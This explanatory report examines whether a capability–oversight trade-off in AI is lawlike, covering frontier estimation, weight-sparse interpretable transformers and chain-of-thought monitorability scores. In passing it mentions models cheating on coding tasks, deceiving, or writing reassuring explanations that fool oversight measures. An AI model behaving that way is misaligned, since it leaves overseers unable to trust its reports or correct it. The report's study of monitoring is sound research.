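# Testing whether a trade-off between AI capability and oversight is a law

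## What it means for a trade-off to be a law

Oversight of an AI system is the ability of people, or of other AI systems, to find out what the system is doing and judge whether it is acceptable. Capability is how well a system performs tasks. Researchers usually measure it by the pass rate on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or by loss, the size of a language model's errors when it predicts text. Oversight has no settled measure, but a common choice is monitorability. This is how accurately a monitor, often a second AI model, can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task, from what the monitor can see. Often the monitor sees the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

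Even capability is hard to reduce to one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. The scale predicted most scores well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A trade-off measured using coding skill could therefore look different if measured using another skill.

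Capability and oversight may conflict. A model that solves harder problems takes steps that fewer people can check, and engineers seeking performance may adopt designs in which less of the work happens in readable text. Some researchers write as if such a conflict were settled. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on keeping AI systems aligned with their designers' intentions while the systems improve themselves, discusses capability and alignment under the heading "fundamental trade-off". The text under that heading makes a weaker claim, that aggressive optimisation for capability "often" degrades alignment and strict constraints "can" limit capability. The difference matters in practice. If more capable systems must be harder to oversee, developers and regulators have to choose how much of each they want, but if the difficulty comes only from present techniques, research can reduce the trade-off.

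### The frontier, and a small example

With one technique (an architecture, a body of training data, a training method) and one budget of computation, a developer can produce many models by changing the settings. Each model has its own capability and oversight, and the attainable set is all the combinations of the two that the developer can reach. The idea comes from economics. *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* (Daouia, Florens and Simar, 2010) defines an industry's attainable set as every pairing of inputs and output in which the inputs can produce the output, and applies the idea to French post offices.

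Each attainable point (*c*, *o*) pairs a level of capability *c* with a level of oversight *o*. A point (*c*′, *o*′) dominates (*c*, *o*) if *c*′ ≥ *c* and *o*′ ≥ *o*, with at least one inequality strict. The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable points that no other attainable point dominates. At these points, a developer cannot raise one quantity without lowering the other.

Suppose there are two model generations, A and B, each a set of models that share a training recipe. Both quantities run from 0 to 100, and each generation can reach three points, written as (capability, oversight):

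| Generation | Cautious setting | Middle setting | Ambitious setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (50, 90) | (60, 80) | (70, 60) |
| B | (60, 90) | (70, 80) | (80, 60) |

Going from (60, 80) to (70, 60) within generation A is movement along the frontier. The developer uses the same technique but picks a different balance, giving up 20 points of oversight for 10 of capability. In the reverse move, the 10 points of capability given up are an oversight tax. The change from A's row to B's row is a frontier shift, because the set of attainable points has changed. Each point in A's row is now dominated by a point in B's.

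If the developer releases A at (60, 80) and B at (80, 60), and outsiders see only those two points, they see capability rise by 20 and oversight fall by 20, which looks like a steep trade-off. But at capability 70, A could reach an oversight of only 60, while B could reach 80. The developer could therefore have released B at (70, 80), where it would be more capable than the released A and no harder to oversee. That change would have been a pure frontier shift. The further move to (80, 60) is along B's frontier, and it accounts for the whole loss of oversight. Economists use a formula to make this kind of split from data when they compare the productivity of countries.

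An outsider with two released points cannot make the split at all. Here are three histories, with the highest oversight attainable at each level of capability:

| History | A at 60 | A at 70 | A at 80 | B at 60 | B at 70 | B at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier moved outward | 80 | 60 | out of reach | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Frontier stayed put | 80 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Frontier moved inward | 80 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 65 | 60 |

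All three rows are consistent with a release of A at (60, 80) and of B at (80, 60). In the top row, the new technique made oversight easier at every level of capability, and in the bottom row it made oversight harder. A second setting of the same generation would help distinguish the rows, but more releases would not help much if each generation contributed only one.

Any frontier with more than one point slopes downward, because a point with more of both quantities would have dominated its neighbour. *SAHOO* states that a gain in capability on the frontier requires a loss of alignment, but this is true by definition for any two desirable quantities. A claim that the trade-off is a law must also cover what happens when the technique changes. One such claim is that no technique will ever get past a certain frontier. A more modest one is that every technique's frontier has more than one point,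 so the most capable model a developer can build is never also the easiest to oversee. Generation B would refute the first claim if somebody had made it about A's frontier. It is consistent with the modest claim, since B's most capable setting is also its worst for oversight.

Frontiers can also cross. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares a standard language-model design with an alternative at equal training computation, using the lowest loss each design achieves at each budget. The curves cross at 2.1 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs, the arithmetic steps of training). The alternative has the lower loss only above that budget, so a comparison at a smaller one would have favored the standard design. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, found the same pattern in a simulation of some 12,000 people leaving a university ceremony. Adding a language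 model to the simulated people made the directions they walked match the real crowd better, but made where they stood and when match it worse. Zhao, Li and Shirado count an extension as expanding what is attainable if it reaches any outcome that nothing in the old design matched or beat, even if it does worse elsewhere. That convention is sensible for oversight too, provided the report of a shift includes where it happened.

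### Frontiers drawn from samples

Nobody observes an attainable set. Researchers observe the systems that somebody built and tested, and they draw a frontier around the best of those.

Suppose testers tried generation B at two settings only, (60, 90) and (80, 60). A standard estimate takes, at each level of capability, the highest oversight among tested systems that are at least that capable. At capability 70 this gives 60, which is 20 points below what B can do. If the scores contain no noise, the estimate can err only in this direction: every tested point is attainable, and a further test can raise the estimate but never lower it. Daouia and colleagues work out how fast the gap closes for the corresponding estimate in economics. With *n* firms and *p* kinds of input, the error shrinks roughly as *n*^(−1/(*p*+1)), provided firms are plentiful right up to the frontier. With one input, halving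 the error takes four times as many firms, and with two inputs it takes eight times as many. Where firms thin out near the frontier, progress is slower still. That is probably the normal condition for oversight, because developers compete on capability and few have tried to find the most overseeable model at a given level of it. (The mathematics also assumes independent firms, and AI developers copy one another's recipes.)

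Noise has the opposite effect, making the measured frontier look better than the true one. Suppose several settings all have a true oversight score of 80, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The best of four settings will score about 85 on average, and the best of sixteen about 89. A frontier includes only the settings that scored best, so noise tends to inflate the scores along its whole length. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of methods for tuning several objectives at once, warns that most of the points on the frontier may simply have been "lucky".

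The effect can be large. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a new version whenever it scored better on a small set of problems. They then compared the final score with accuracy on 600 problems not used in the selection. The final score was too high by 13 to 20 points with 16 problems in the selection set, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In the two-generation example, an error of 20 points would be enough to produce B's whole advantage at capability 70.

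We have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The shortfall depends on how many settings the testers tried, and the excess depends heavily on how many problems they used for each setting, so reducing one error on a fixed budget tends to increase the other. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting how many configurations and repeated runs are behind each frontier. Retesting the winning settings on new problems also helps. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused problems removed the average bias in a reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

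Another option is to estimate a high percentile instead of the maximum. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use thousands of models to study the benchmark accuracy that developers can attain from a given amount of training computation. They estimate the level that 98 per cent of models fall below, because every model family has some freak scores. But this estimate describes only the models that people have made. The researchers acknowledge that the true boundary is higher if a rare recipe does consistently better.

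### Regularities, invariant relations and impossibilities

"More capable models are harder to oversee" can be a claim of three quite different strengths.

The weakest version of such a law is a regularity in past releases. It predicts that the next model, if made in much the same way, will fall near the same line. A run of later models that miss the line would refute it, but a single exception would not. Zhang and colleagues ran a proper test of this kind by fitting a boundary relating capability to computation to models from one period, then checking it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent, but on hard mathematics problems the boundary kept moving up.

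It is not even clear that oversight regularly gets harder as capability rises. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports weak correlations between capability and monitorability in small open models, and their sign varies by model and domain. In one model, the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions in other domains. In another, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in coding.

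Even a perfect regularity would not settle much, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s. A thing is "grue" if somebody examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two imply different colours for the first emerald examined afterwards. Goodman called generalisations that we may extend to new cases lawlike, or projectible, and asked what sets them apart, since agreement with past cases does not. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, stresses that Goodman's target was science in general, and that solving the riddle for "grue" alone would not solve it. The same problem arises for oversight, because "oversight falls as capability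 rises" and "oversight falls as capability rises in models released before 2027, and rises with it afterwards" fit the same past releases. A new training method in 2027 could make the second true, even though it sounds contrived.

A stronger claim is that the relation survives deliberate changes. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, builds an account of explanation on this idea. A generalisation is invariant if it would still hold under some range of changes, called its domain of invariance. Surviving some change or other is easy. Woodward's example is "all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes", which would still be true if Mars were somewhere else. It would be false if someone put a penny in the pocket, because the penny would not become a dime. The most important changes are interventions on the things the generalisation relates.

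An intervention on X, in Woodward's sense, changes X from outside, affects Y only through X, if at all, and is uncorrelated with Y's other causes. For example, a falling barometer reading is associated with storms because air pressure drives both. Someone who sets the dial at random and holds it there has intervened on the reading, and the association disappears. Successive model releases are not interventions of this kind, because a new generation usually brings a new training recipe, which may affect capability and oversight by separate routes, as air pressure affects the dial and the storm. To find out whether capability itself makes oversight harder, researchers have to raise capability in several different ways, including ways that leave the rest of the recipe unchanged.

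A close fit is little evidence that a relation will hold when conditions change. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 imagined measuring a car's top speed against the pressure on its throttle. On a flat, dry road the relation could be very exact and useful for driving, but it would break if someone cleaned the spark plugs or changed the fuel. The laws of thermodynamics would still hold for the car after those changes. A smooth curve of oversight against capability, measured within one training recipe, could likewise break when the recipe changes.

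Invariance comes in degrees on this view. Hitchcock and Woodward reject the strict division of true generalisations into laws and accidents, and Woodward (2018), in *Laws*, describes laws themselves as generalisations that stay stable under various sorts of change. Lange (1999), in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, accepts that an accident can have a certain invariance but denies that a continuum joins accidents to laws. Whichever account of laws is right, a developer choosing a design needs to know which changes a trade-off has survived. This report therefore calls a trade-off lawlike if it persists, within a stated range, when people change techniques, architectures, training data and measures.

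AI researchers already know part of the range over which one relation holds. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) examines how a model's performance improves with data or computation, and what happens to that relation when researchers transform the data. Transformations that lose no information preserve the relation, while those that lose information change it predictably. In a test with noise added to time series, the predicted exponents were accurate to within 3 per cent. A lawlike claim about oversight would similarly need to state the range it covers and predict that the trade-off will persist after a specified change that nobody has yet tried. A reproducible system within that range that avoids the trade-off would refute the claim.

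The strongest claim is a proved impossibility. It predicts that no system satisfying certain assumptions will ever pass a certain bound, regardless of who builds it or their budget. An error in the proof would undermine the claim, but if the proof is valid, no experiment can refute it. An experiment can still produce a system beyond the bound, but that system must violate one of the assumptions, so the theorem does not apply to it. Most of the argument over an impossibility result is therefore about whether its assumptions describe real models and real overseers. Woodward also treats impossibility claims separately. "Nothing material can accelerate past the speed of light" does not describe how one quantity changes with another, so it has no variable to intervene on, although nothing physically possible would disrupt it.

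### What a failed search is worth

One system that reaches (70, 80), and does so again when other people build it, would refute the claim that no technique can, but a hundred failed attempts would not prove the claim. If, for illustration, one in a hundred of the techniques worth trying would work, fifty independent attempts would all fail about 61 per cent of the time. Someone who started at even odds between "impossible" and "one in a hundred works" would therefore put the probability of "impossible" at about 62 per cent after those fifty failures. The chance of missing a working technique falls to 5 per cent only after around 300 independent attempts. Real attempts are far from independent, since most start from the same few architectures and training methods, so the number needed would be higher.

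The history of AI is another reason to be cautious about calling a trade-off a law. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews the failures of AI systems at research and points out that nearly all of them came from models that have since been replaced, and that abilities missing in one generation have appeared in the next. Oversight techniques that are missing now could likewise appear later, though nothing guarantees it.

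A failure is more informative when we know the reason for it. Zhao and colleagues list some signs that a design has reached its limit: the best settings lie at a bound that is independently justified, the failing score barely changes across settings, or the design has no way to produce the required behaviour. They call these "diagnostics rather than proofs". The signs also concern only one design, and another may not share its limits.

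A single measurement of (70, 80) does not establish a counterexample, because it may be the luckiest of many. The result has to hold on fresh test problems and when a second team repeats the work. The oversight score must also still measure oversight, because a model that has learned to write reassuring explanations could score well while becoming harder to oversee. A counterexample refutes only claims about all techniques in the range, so it would not refute the claim that most present techniques reduce oversight somewhat.

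### Equal computation and equal capability

Researchers who deliberately change a technique must choose what to hold fixed. In a compute-matched comparison, the systems use the same amount of computation, in training or in use. This shows what a technique achieves with a given amount of computation, though the systems may differ in capability.

A capability-matched comparison takes systems with the same capability score, whatever computation they used, and compares how hard they are to oversee. This shows whether one system is harder to oversee for a reason other than being better at its tasks.

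Matching computation requires a careful choice of units. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies a first phase of training on synthetic text, whose small vocabulary means each token (a word or piece of a word) takes less computation to process. Most of its comparisons therefore equalise FLOPs and let the synthetic phase run for more steps. To match the computation used in running models, *Escher-Loop* (2026) gives each method a budget of 10 million tokens per task and counts a token read as a quarter of a token written, based on their relative prices.

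In the two-generation example, the capability-matched comparison at capability 70 gives 80 for B and 60 for A. If B took ten times as much computation to train, the comparison no longer shows that B's recipe is better, because A's recipe might also have reached (70, 80) with as much computation.

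## Weight-sparse language models: tracing a frontier with one dial

A neural network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. In an ordinary, or dense, language model, almost all of them are nonzero. Each neuron connects to thousands of others and responds to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to follow any one computation in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are exactly zero, leaving far fewer connections to follow.

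The experiment is useful for studying trade-offs because changing one setting, the number of nonzero weights, trades a model's capability against its readability while the architecture, data and training method stay the same. Changing the model's total size has a different effect.

### Making a sparse model and finding its circuits

The models are small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, trained to predict Python code. After each training step, the training program keeps the largest entries in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then steadily lowers the number it keeps, usually over the first half of training, until it reaches a target number of nonzero weights, called L0. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

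L0 controls how many connections the model has and, at a fixed total size, how many the average neuron has. A neuron with only a few connections cannot spread a concept across hundreds of others the way neurons in dense models do.

To measure how readable a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one task the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and in another it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They put a switch on every node. A node is a neuron, a channel in the attention mechanism (which carries information from earlier words to later ones), or a point where a component reads from or writes to the values that pass between layers. Switching a node off freezes it at its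 average value over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the prompt. An optimiser then searched for switch settings that kept both the task loss and the number of active nodes low.

A task's circuit is the set of nodes that remain when the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent on the right answer. The circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, that join two of its nodes. A model's score is the geometric mean of circuit size across the 20 tasks.

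Circuit size stands in for interpretability because a complete explanation of a behaviour has to account for every edge in its circuit. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough connections for a person to check. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. A program can also compute circuit size for every model in a sweep, while the researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

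The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's at similar loss on the training data. Because the comparison matches capability, the dense model's larger circuits are not a side effect of it predicting code better.

### Changing L0 and enlarging the model

Lowering L0 while holding the total number of weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the loss higher, which is movement along the frontier. When Gao and colleagues repeated the sweep with wider layers, the whole frontier moved towards lower loss and smaller circuits. Both quantities improve if the model grows while L0 stays the same. Because the experiment covers several values of L0 at each model size, it can separate movement along the frontier from a shift of the frontier itself. An outsider with only one released model per generation cannot separate the two.

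Both quantities can improve because a larger model with the same L0 can do anything the smaller one can if its extra weights are zero. There are also more places to put its connections, and fewer connections per neuron. Spreading a million nonzero weights over 40,000 neurons instead of 10,000 reduces the average from 100 per neuron to 25.

Sweeping one setting traces the frontier only if the other settings are already as good as they can be, and they probably were not. The researchers found a bug in the schedule that lowers L0, saw that fixing it made the models very slightly worse on both loss and circuit size, and left it in. There may therefore be a better recipe that nobody has looked for. The researchers also swept the sparsity of activations (the values that neurons pass on). Moderate sparsity helped, but models with even sparser activations were worse than others on both measures,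 so they lie inside the frontier.

Whether capability and interpretability trade off also seems to depend on how interpretability is measured. Gao and colleagues tried a second measure, which tests whether a circuit still works when each node can take only two values. A node that is simply on or off is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. On this measure, raising L0 at a fixed total size generally made the models more interpretable, although the results were noisy. Raising L0 also improves capability, so the two generally improved together.

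### What the comparison held fixed

The 16-fold reduction in circuit size requires far more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much, in both training and use, as dense models of comparable capability.

Part of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics chips get most of their speed from units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and nonzero weights scattered at random do not fit into blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for the general-purpose units that can skip the zeros. The general-purpose units are faster only when fewer than about 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero. Training adds further inefficiency because the model starts out dense, the program still computes updates for the zeroed weights, and many neurons end up contributing nothing.

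We can thus count a sparse model's computation in two ways, and *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of sparse training on limited text, uses both. Training takes about six floating-point operations per weight per token. The sparse count includes only the nonzero weights, while the dense count includes all of them. Suppose two models each have a million nonzero weights, one out of 100 million weights and the other out of 400 million. By the sparse count, each needs about 6 million operations per token. By the dense count, the first needs about 600 million and the second about 2.4 billion.

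For a fixed number of training tokens, the choice of count decides which of the two effects is compute-matched:

| Change | Computation, sparse count | Computation, dense count |
|---|---|---|
| Lower L0, same total size | falls | stays the same |
| Larger total size, same L0 | stays the same | rises |

No single count makes both comparisons fair. By the dense count, which is closer to the computation a developer needs today, the larger models used more computation. The outward shift of the frontier therefore shows what this technique gains from more computation. It would show a gain at equal computation only on hardware that skipped zeros without overhead. Gao and colleagues doubt that such hardware is possible, because connecting any memory cell to any multiplier takes up space on the chip.

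A frontier matched on parameters covers models of one total size, however much compute each took to train. A frontier matched on compute covers every model that can be trained with a given amount of compute, including a smaller dense model trained for longer. According to *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023), if developers train a dense model for 100,000 steps and then remove half its weights, the fair comparison is with a dense model half the size trained for 200,000 steps, plus extra training to match the compute used to remove the weights. Matching on parameters alone leaves out that smaller model's longer training, and so understates the compute that sparsity requires.

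### The tax as a compute multiplier

The oversight tax can be stated as *k*, the factor by which a sparse model's computation must exceed a dense model's to reach the same loss. OpenAI's "monitorability tax" similarly describes what is given up for readable reasoning. Whether the trade-off is a law depends on how *k* changes as models grow.

Researchers commonly find that loss falls with training computation *C* as *E* + *aC*^(−*α*). *E* is the loss that no amount of computation removes, *a* sets the height of the curve, and the exponent *α* sets how fast it falls. Suppose both designs have the same *E*. A sparse model trained with computation *C* then matches a dense model trained with *C*/*k* when

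*a*_sparse · *C*^(−*α*_sparse) = *a*_dense · (*C*/*k*)^(−*α*_dense).

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*a*_sparse/*a*_dense)^(1/*α*_dense) · *C*^(1 − *α*_sparse/*α*_dense).

If the exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero, so *k* is the same at every scale. Even a small difference in height between the curves can make *k* large. With both exponents at 0.05, *k* is about 100 if the sparse curve is 26 per cent higher than the dense one. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) derives the constant case for a different pair of architectures and points out that the difference in loss still shrinks towards zero as computation grows. The gap in loss can therefore narrow without the tax falling.

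If the exponents are 0.05 for the dense design and 0.04 for the sparse one, and *a* is equal, then *k* = *C*^0.2, where *C* is the sparse model's computation in units of the level at which both designs need the same amount of computation. Each 100,000-fold rise in *C* multiplies *k* by ten. (Measured against the dense model's computation, *k* grows as *C*^0.25, or tenfold for each 10,000-fold rise.) If *a* differs as well, *k* starts from another level but grows at the same rate, for instance from 100 to 1,000.

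If *k* is constant, anyone with *k* times the training compute can get the same capability with smaller circuits, and better chips or software would lower *k* at every scale. The extra compute can also be expressed as a delay. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a constant *k* of 100 would keep sparse models a little over three years behind dense ones, and a *k* of 1,000 would keep them about five years behind. With the exponents above, the delay would instead lengthen by about ten weeks every year.

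If capability and readability conflict more as models improve, *k* should grow. Engineering that cut the computation needed for sparse training tenfold would then help only until the next 100,000-fold rise in computation cancelled the gain. A higher *E* for the sparse design would be worse, because dense models could then reach losses that no sparse model could match with any amount of computation.

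Even if *k* grew, that would at first tell us only about two designs. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language before transformers, and found that LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. That growing penalty was specific to the LSTM, and developers escaped it by switching to transformers. To support a law about readable models, *k* would have to keep growing across several different ways of making models readable.

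### Which kind of tax the evidence suggests

Gao and colleagues' range of 100 to 1,000 is too wide to show whether *k* grows. It spans a factor of ten, and in the example *k* would grow by that much over a 100,000-fold rise in computation.

Work on milder sparsity suggests that the penalty for sparsity stays constant as models grow. Frantar and colleagues trained 48 language models and 112 image models with up to 87.5 per cent of their weights at zero. When they plotted loss against the number of nonzero weights, each level of sparsity gave a nearly parallel line. In their fitted formula, sparsity changes a coefficient but not the exponents for size and data. If those exponents are *b* and *d*, the lowest loss achievable with a budget *C* falls as *C*^(−*bd*/(*b*+*d*)), so sparsity does not change that exponent either. The formula's prediction was also close for a model with almost seven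 times as many nonzero weights as any used to fit it.

But a model with 87.5 per cent of its weights at zero keeps 1 in 8, while the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues keep 1 in 1,000. When models kept 1 in 64, Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results than their formula predicts. Wu and colleagues even found that when text is scarce and models must train on it repeatedly, moderately sparse models can match the best dense loss with 8 to 10 times less training computation. Neither Frantar's group nor Wu's tested whether its models were easier to understand, so these savings may end well before models are sparse enough for their circuits to be readable.

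*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) did measure both, using a different kind of sparsity. Its models keep all their weights, but only the *K* most active neurons in each layer's main block can fire at once. The researchers trained 35 small models on children's stories, with widths *M* from 1 to 64 and *K* from 8 to no limit, and fitted the loss as 1.696 · *M*^(−0.038) · *K*^(−0.015). By this fit, a model whose *K* is cut from 64 to 8 must be about 2.3 times as wide to reach the same loss, whatever its starting width.

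To measure readability, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe what makes a neuron fire and then use the description to sort new examples. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time for a sparse model and 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sparse model had eight times as many of these neurons per layer. Making a model more readable at the same loss therefore seems to take a fixed increase in width, though this was measured only in five-layer models. The approach may also work less well at the edge of the grid, where 22.9 per cent of the neurons in the widest model with the smallest *K* were dead.

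Measuring *k* properly would require tuning each design separately. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found that a change to the transformer improved its exponent, but the improvement disappeared when they reused settings tuned for the standard version. A sparse design trained with borrowed settings could likewise seem to have a growing tax only because its tuning got worse with scale. Chen and colleagues also tested one of their fitted curves on a run that used eight times more computation than any in the fit, and the loss was slightly lower than predicted. The same test on sparse models would be far more informative about *k* than another estimate at one scale.

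The measurement would also have to hold readability fixed. A developer can always lower a sparse model's loss by raising L0, but the circuits then grow and the model becomes more like an ordinary dense one. Gao and colleagues found that training on more text also lowered the loss but generally enlarged the circuits. The *k* relevant to oversight is the extra computation needed to reach a given loss with circuits no larger than a given size. It could grow even if the simpler *k* stayed constant.

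There is already a hint of this. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and the abstract of the conference version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2026) still lists this as a challenge. The largest version of GPT-3, whose capability they hope to reach, has 175 billion parameters. The obstacle may be technical, since better methods could fix dead neurons and the poor search for which weights to keep. Gao and colleagues also allow that it may be deeper, because more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

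Developers may be able to deploy an ordinary dense model and use a less efficient sparse one only for inspection. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned "bridges" that translate between the internal values of the two. When they changed a node for quotation marks in the sparse model and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. The results are preliminary and cover two simple tasks. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train interpretable models from scratch as a downside of the method, but one worth accepting because the circuits are so clean.

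### Whether small circuits help an overseer

A small circuit is useful to an overseer only if the model uses it to compute its answer. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on three tasks in English. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, but only some did on the third. Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", needs about 10 nodes. The original model is unlikely to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task. The program can delete almost any set of nodes, so it probably assembled a mechanism from the ones that were left.

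Another of Drori's tests used sentences about two people in which the correct pronoun matches the first person named. During pruning, the two people were always of opposite sex, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. On new sentences with two people of the same sex, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none, so an overseer who trusted one of those circuits would have expected the model to choose the wrong pronoun.

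Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori's choice to set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits, may also be part of the problem. But the 16-fold figure comes from the same kind of search, which returns the smallest circuit that gets the answers right, and this may be smaller than the one the model uses. If the search underestimates circuit size more for sparse models than for dense ones, the true ratio is below 16. Gao and colleagues checked that deleting a circuit ruins the full model's performance on the task, so the nodes they found matter, but others may matter too.

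Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test one weight at a time, without pruning. They delete a weight, record where in a body of text the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model for a short rule that describes those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". Then they restore the weight only where the rule applies. If the rule is good, this recovers most of the lost performance, while restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply recovers little. They keep the best of about 100 candidate rules for each weight. Since that rule could have scored well by chance, they retest it on ten fresh samples of text.

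| Model | Weights with a good rule, original text | Weights with a good rule, after retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only. Without the retest, the dense models would have looked more than half as interpretable as Drori's sparse one; with it, almost none of their weights count as interpretable. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text, although the test does not equalise their loss. The result is good evidence that sparse training changes the model itself and does not merely make pruning easier. Still, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable rule, and an overseer can use a rule to see when a weight matters but not what it computes.

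The best evidence that circuits can help with oversight comes from a task about closing brackets in nested lists. Gao and colleagues found that the model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Both the full, unpruned model and dense models of similar capability made this error. The researchers had used a circuit to predict a failure they had not yet seen, which is much closer to what an overseer needs than a low edge count.

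It is still one success, on a behaviour the researchers chose in advance for its simplicity. An overseer usually does not know which behaviour to look for, and the most concerning ones, such as deception, have no list of two-way choices to prune against. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. Drori recommends finding a good measure of whether a circuit is faithful to the model, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have the smaller circuits.

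## Chain-of-thought monitoring compared at equal capability and equal compute

Tracing circuits works best on specially trained models, but an overseer can read the chain of thought of an ordinary one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studied how much information a monitor gets from reading it, and how this changes as models reason for longer or get more pretraining (the initial training on text) or more reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers. All three can raise capability, but they had different effects on monitorability.

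### Three kinds of test and one score

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds. Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. Process tests use problems with few valid routes to a solution and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can use the model's reasoning or actions to predict something that testers can establish from the result, such as cheating on a coding task. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the datasets so that other developers could run the same tests.

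The score is the true positive rate (how often the monitor flags cases that have the property) times the true negative rate (how often it clears cases that don't). A monitor that catches 90 per cent of cheating and clears 95 per cent of honest runs scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

In intervention tests, testers also have to sample each problem many times with and without a hint, because they cannot tell from a single answer whether the model would have given it anyway. If a model gives a certain answer 20 per cent of the time without a hint and 80 per cent of the time with one, the hint accounts for at least 60 of those 80 points, or three quarters of the answers, but testers cannot tell which ones. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes the score for these tests as combining the monitor's sensitivity with the geometric mean of two measures of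 specificity.

A score for comparing models should not depend on how often they misbehave. F1, a common alternative to OpenAI's score, depends on this because it includes precision, the share of the monitor's flags that are correct. A blog post, *CoT monitorability* (2026), describes hypothetical models whose reasoning is equally transparent, so that the monitor is right about 99 per cent of bad runs and 99 per cent of good ones. For a model that cheats in 90 per cent of runs, F1 is 0.99. For one that cheats in 1 per cent, the post's formula gives 0.66. In 10,000 runs of the second model, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 bad ones but also raises 99 false alarms, so half its flags are wrong. OpenAI's score is 0.98 for both models. If more capable models cheated less, F1 would show monitorability falling with capability even though their reasoning was just as easy to read.

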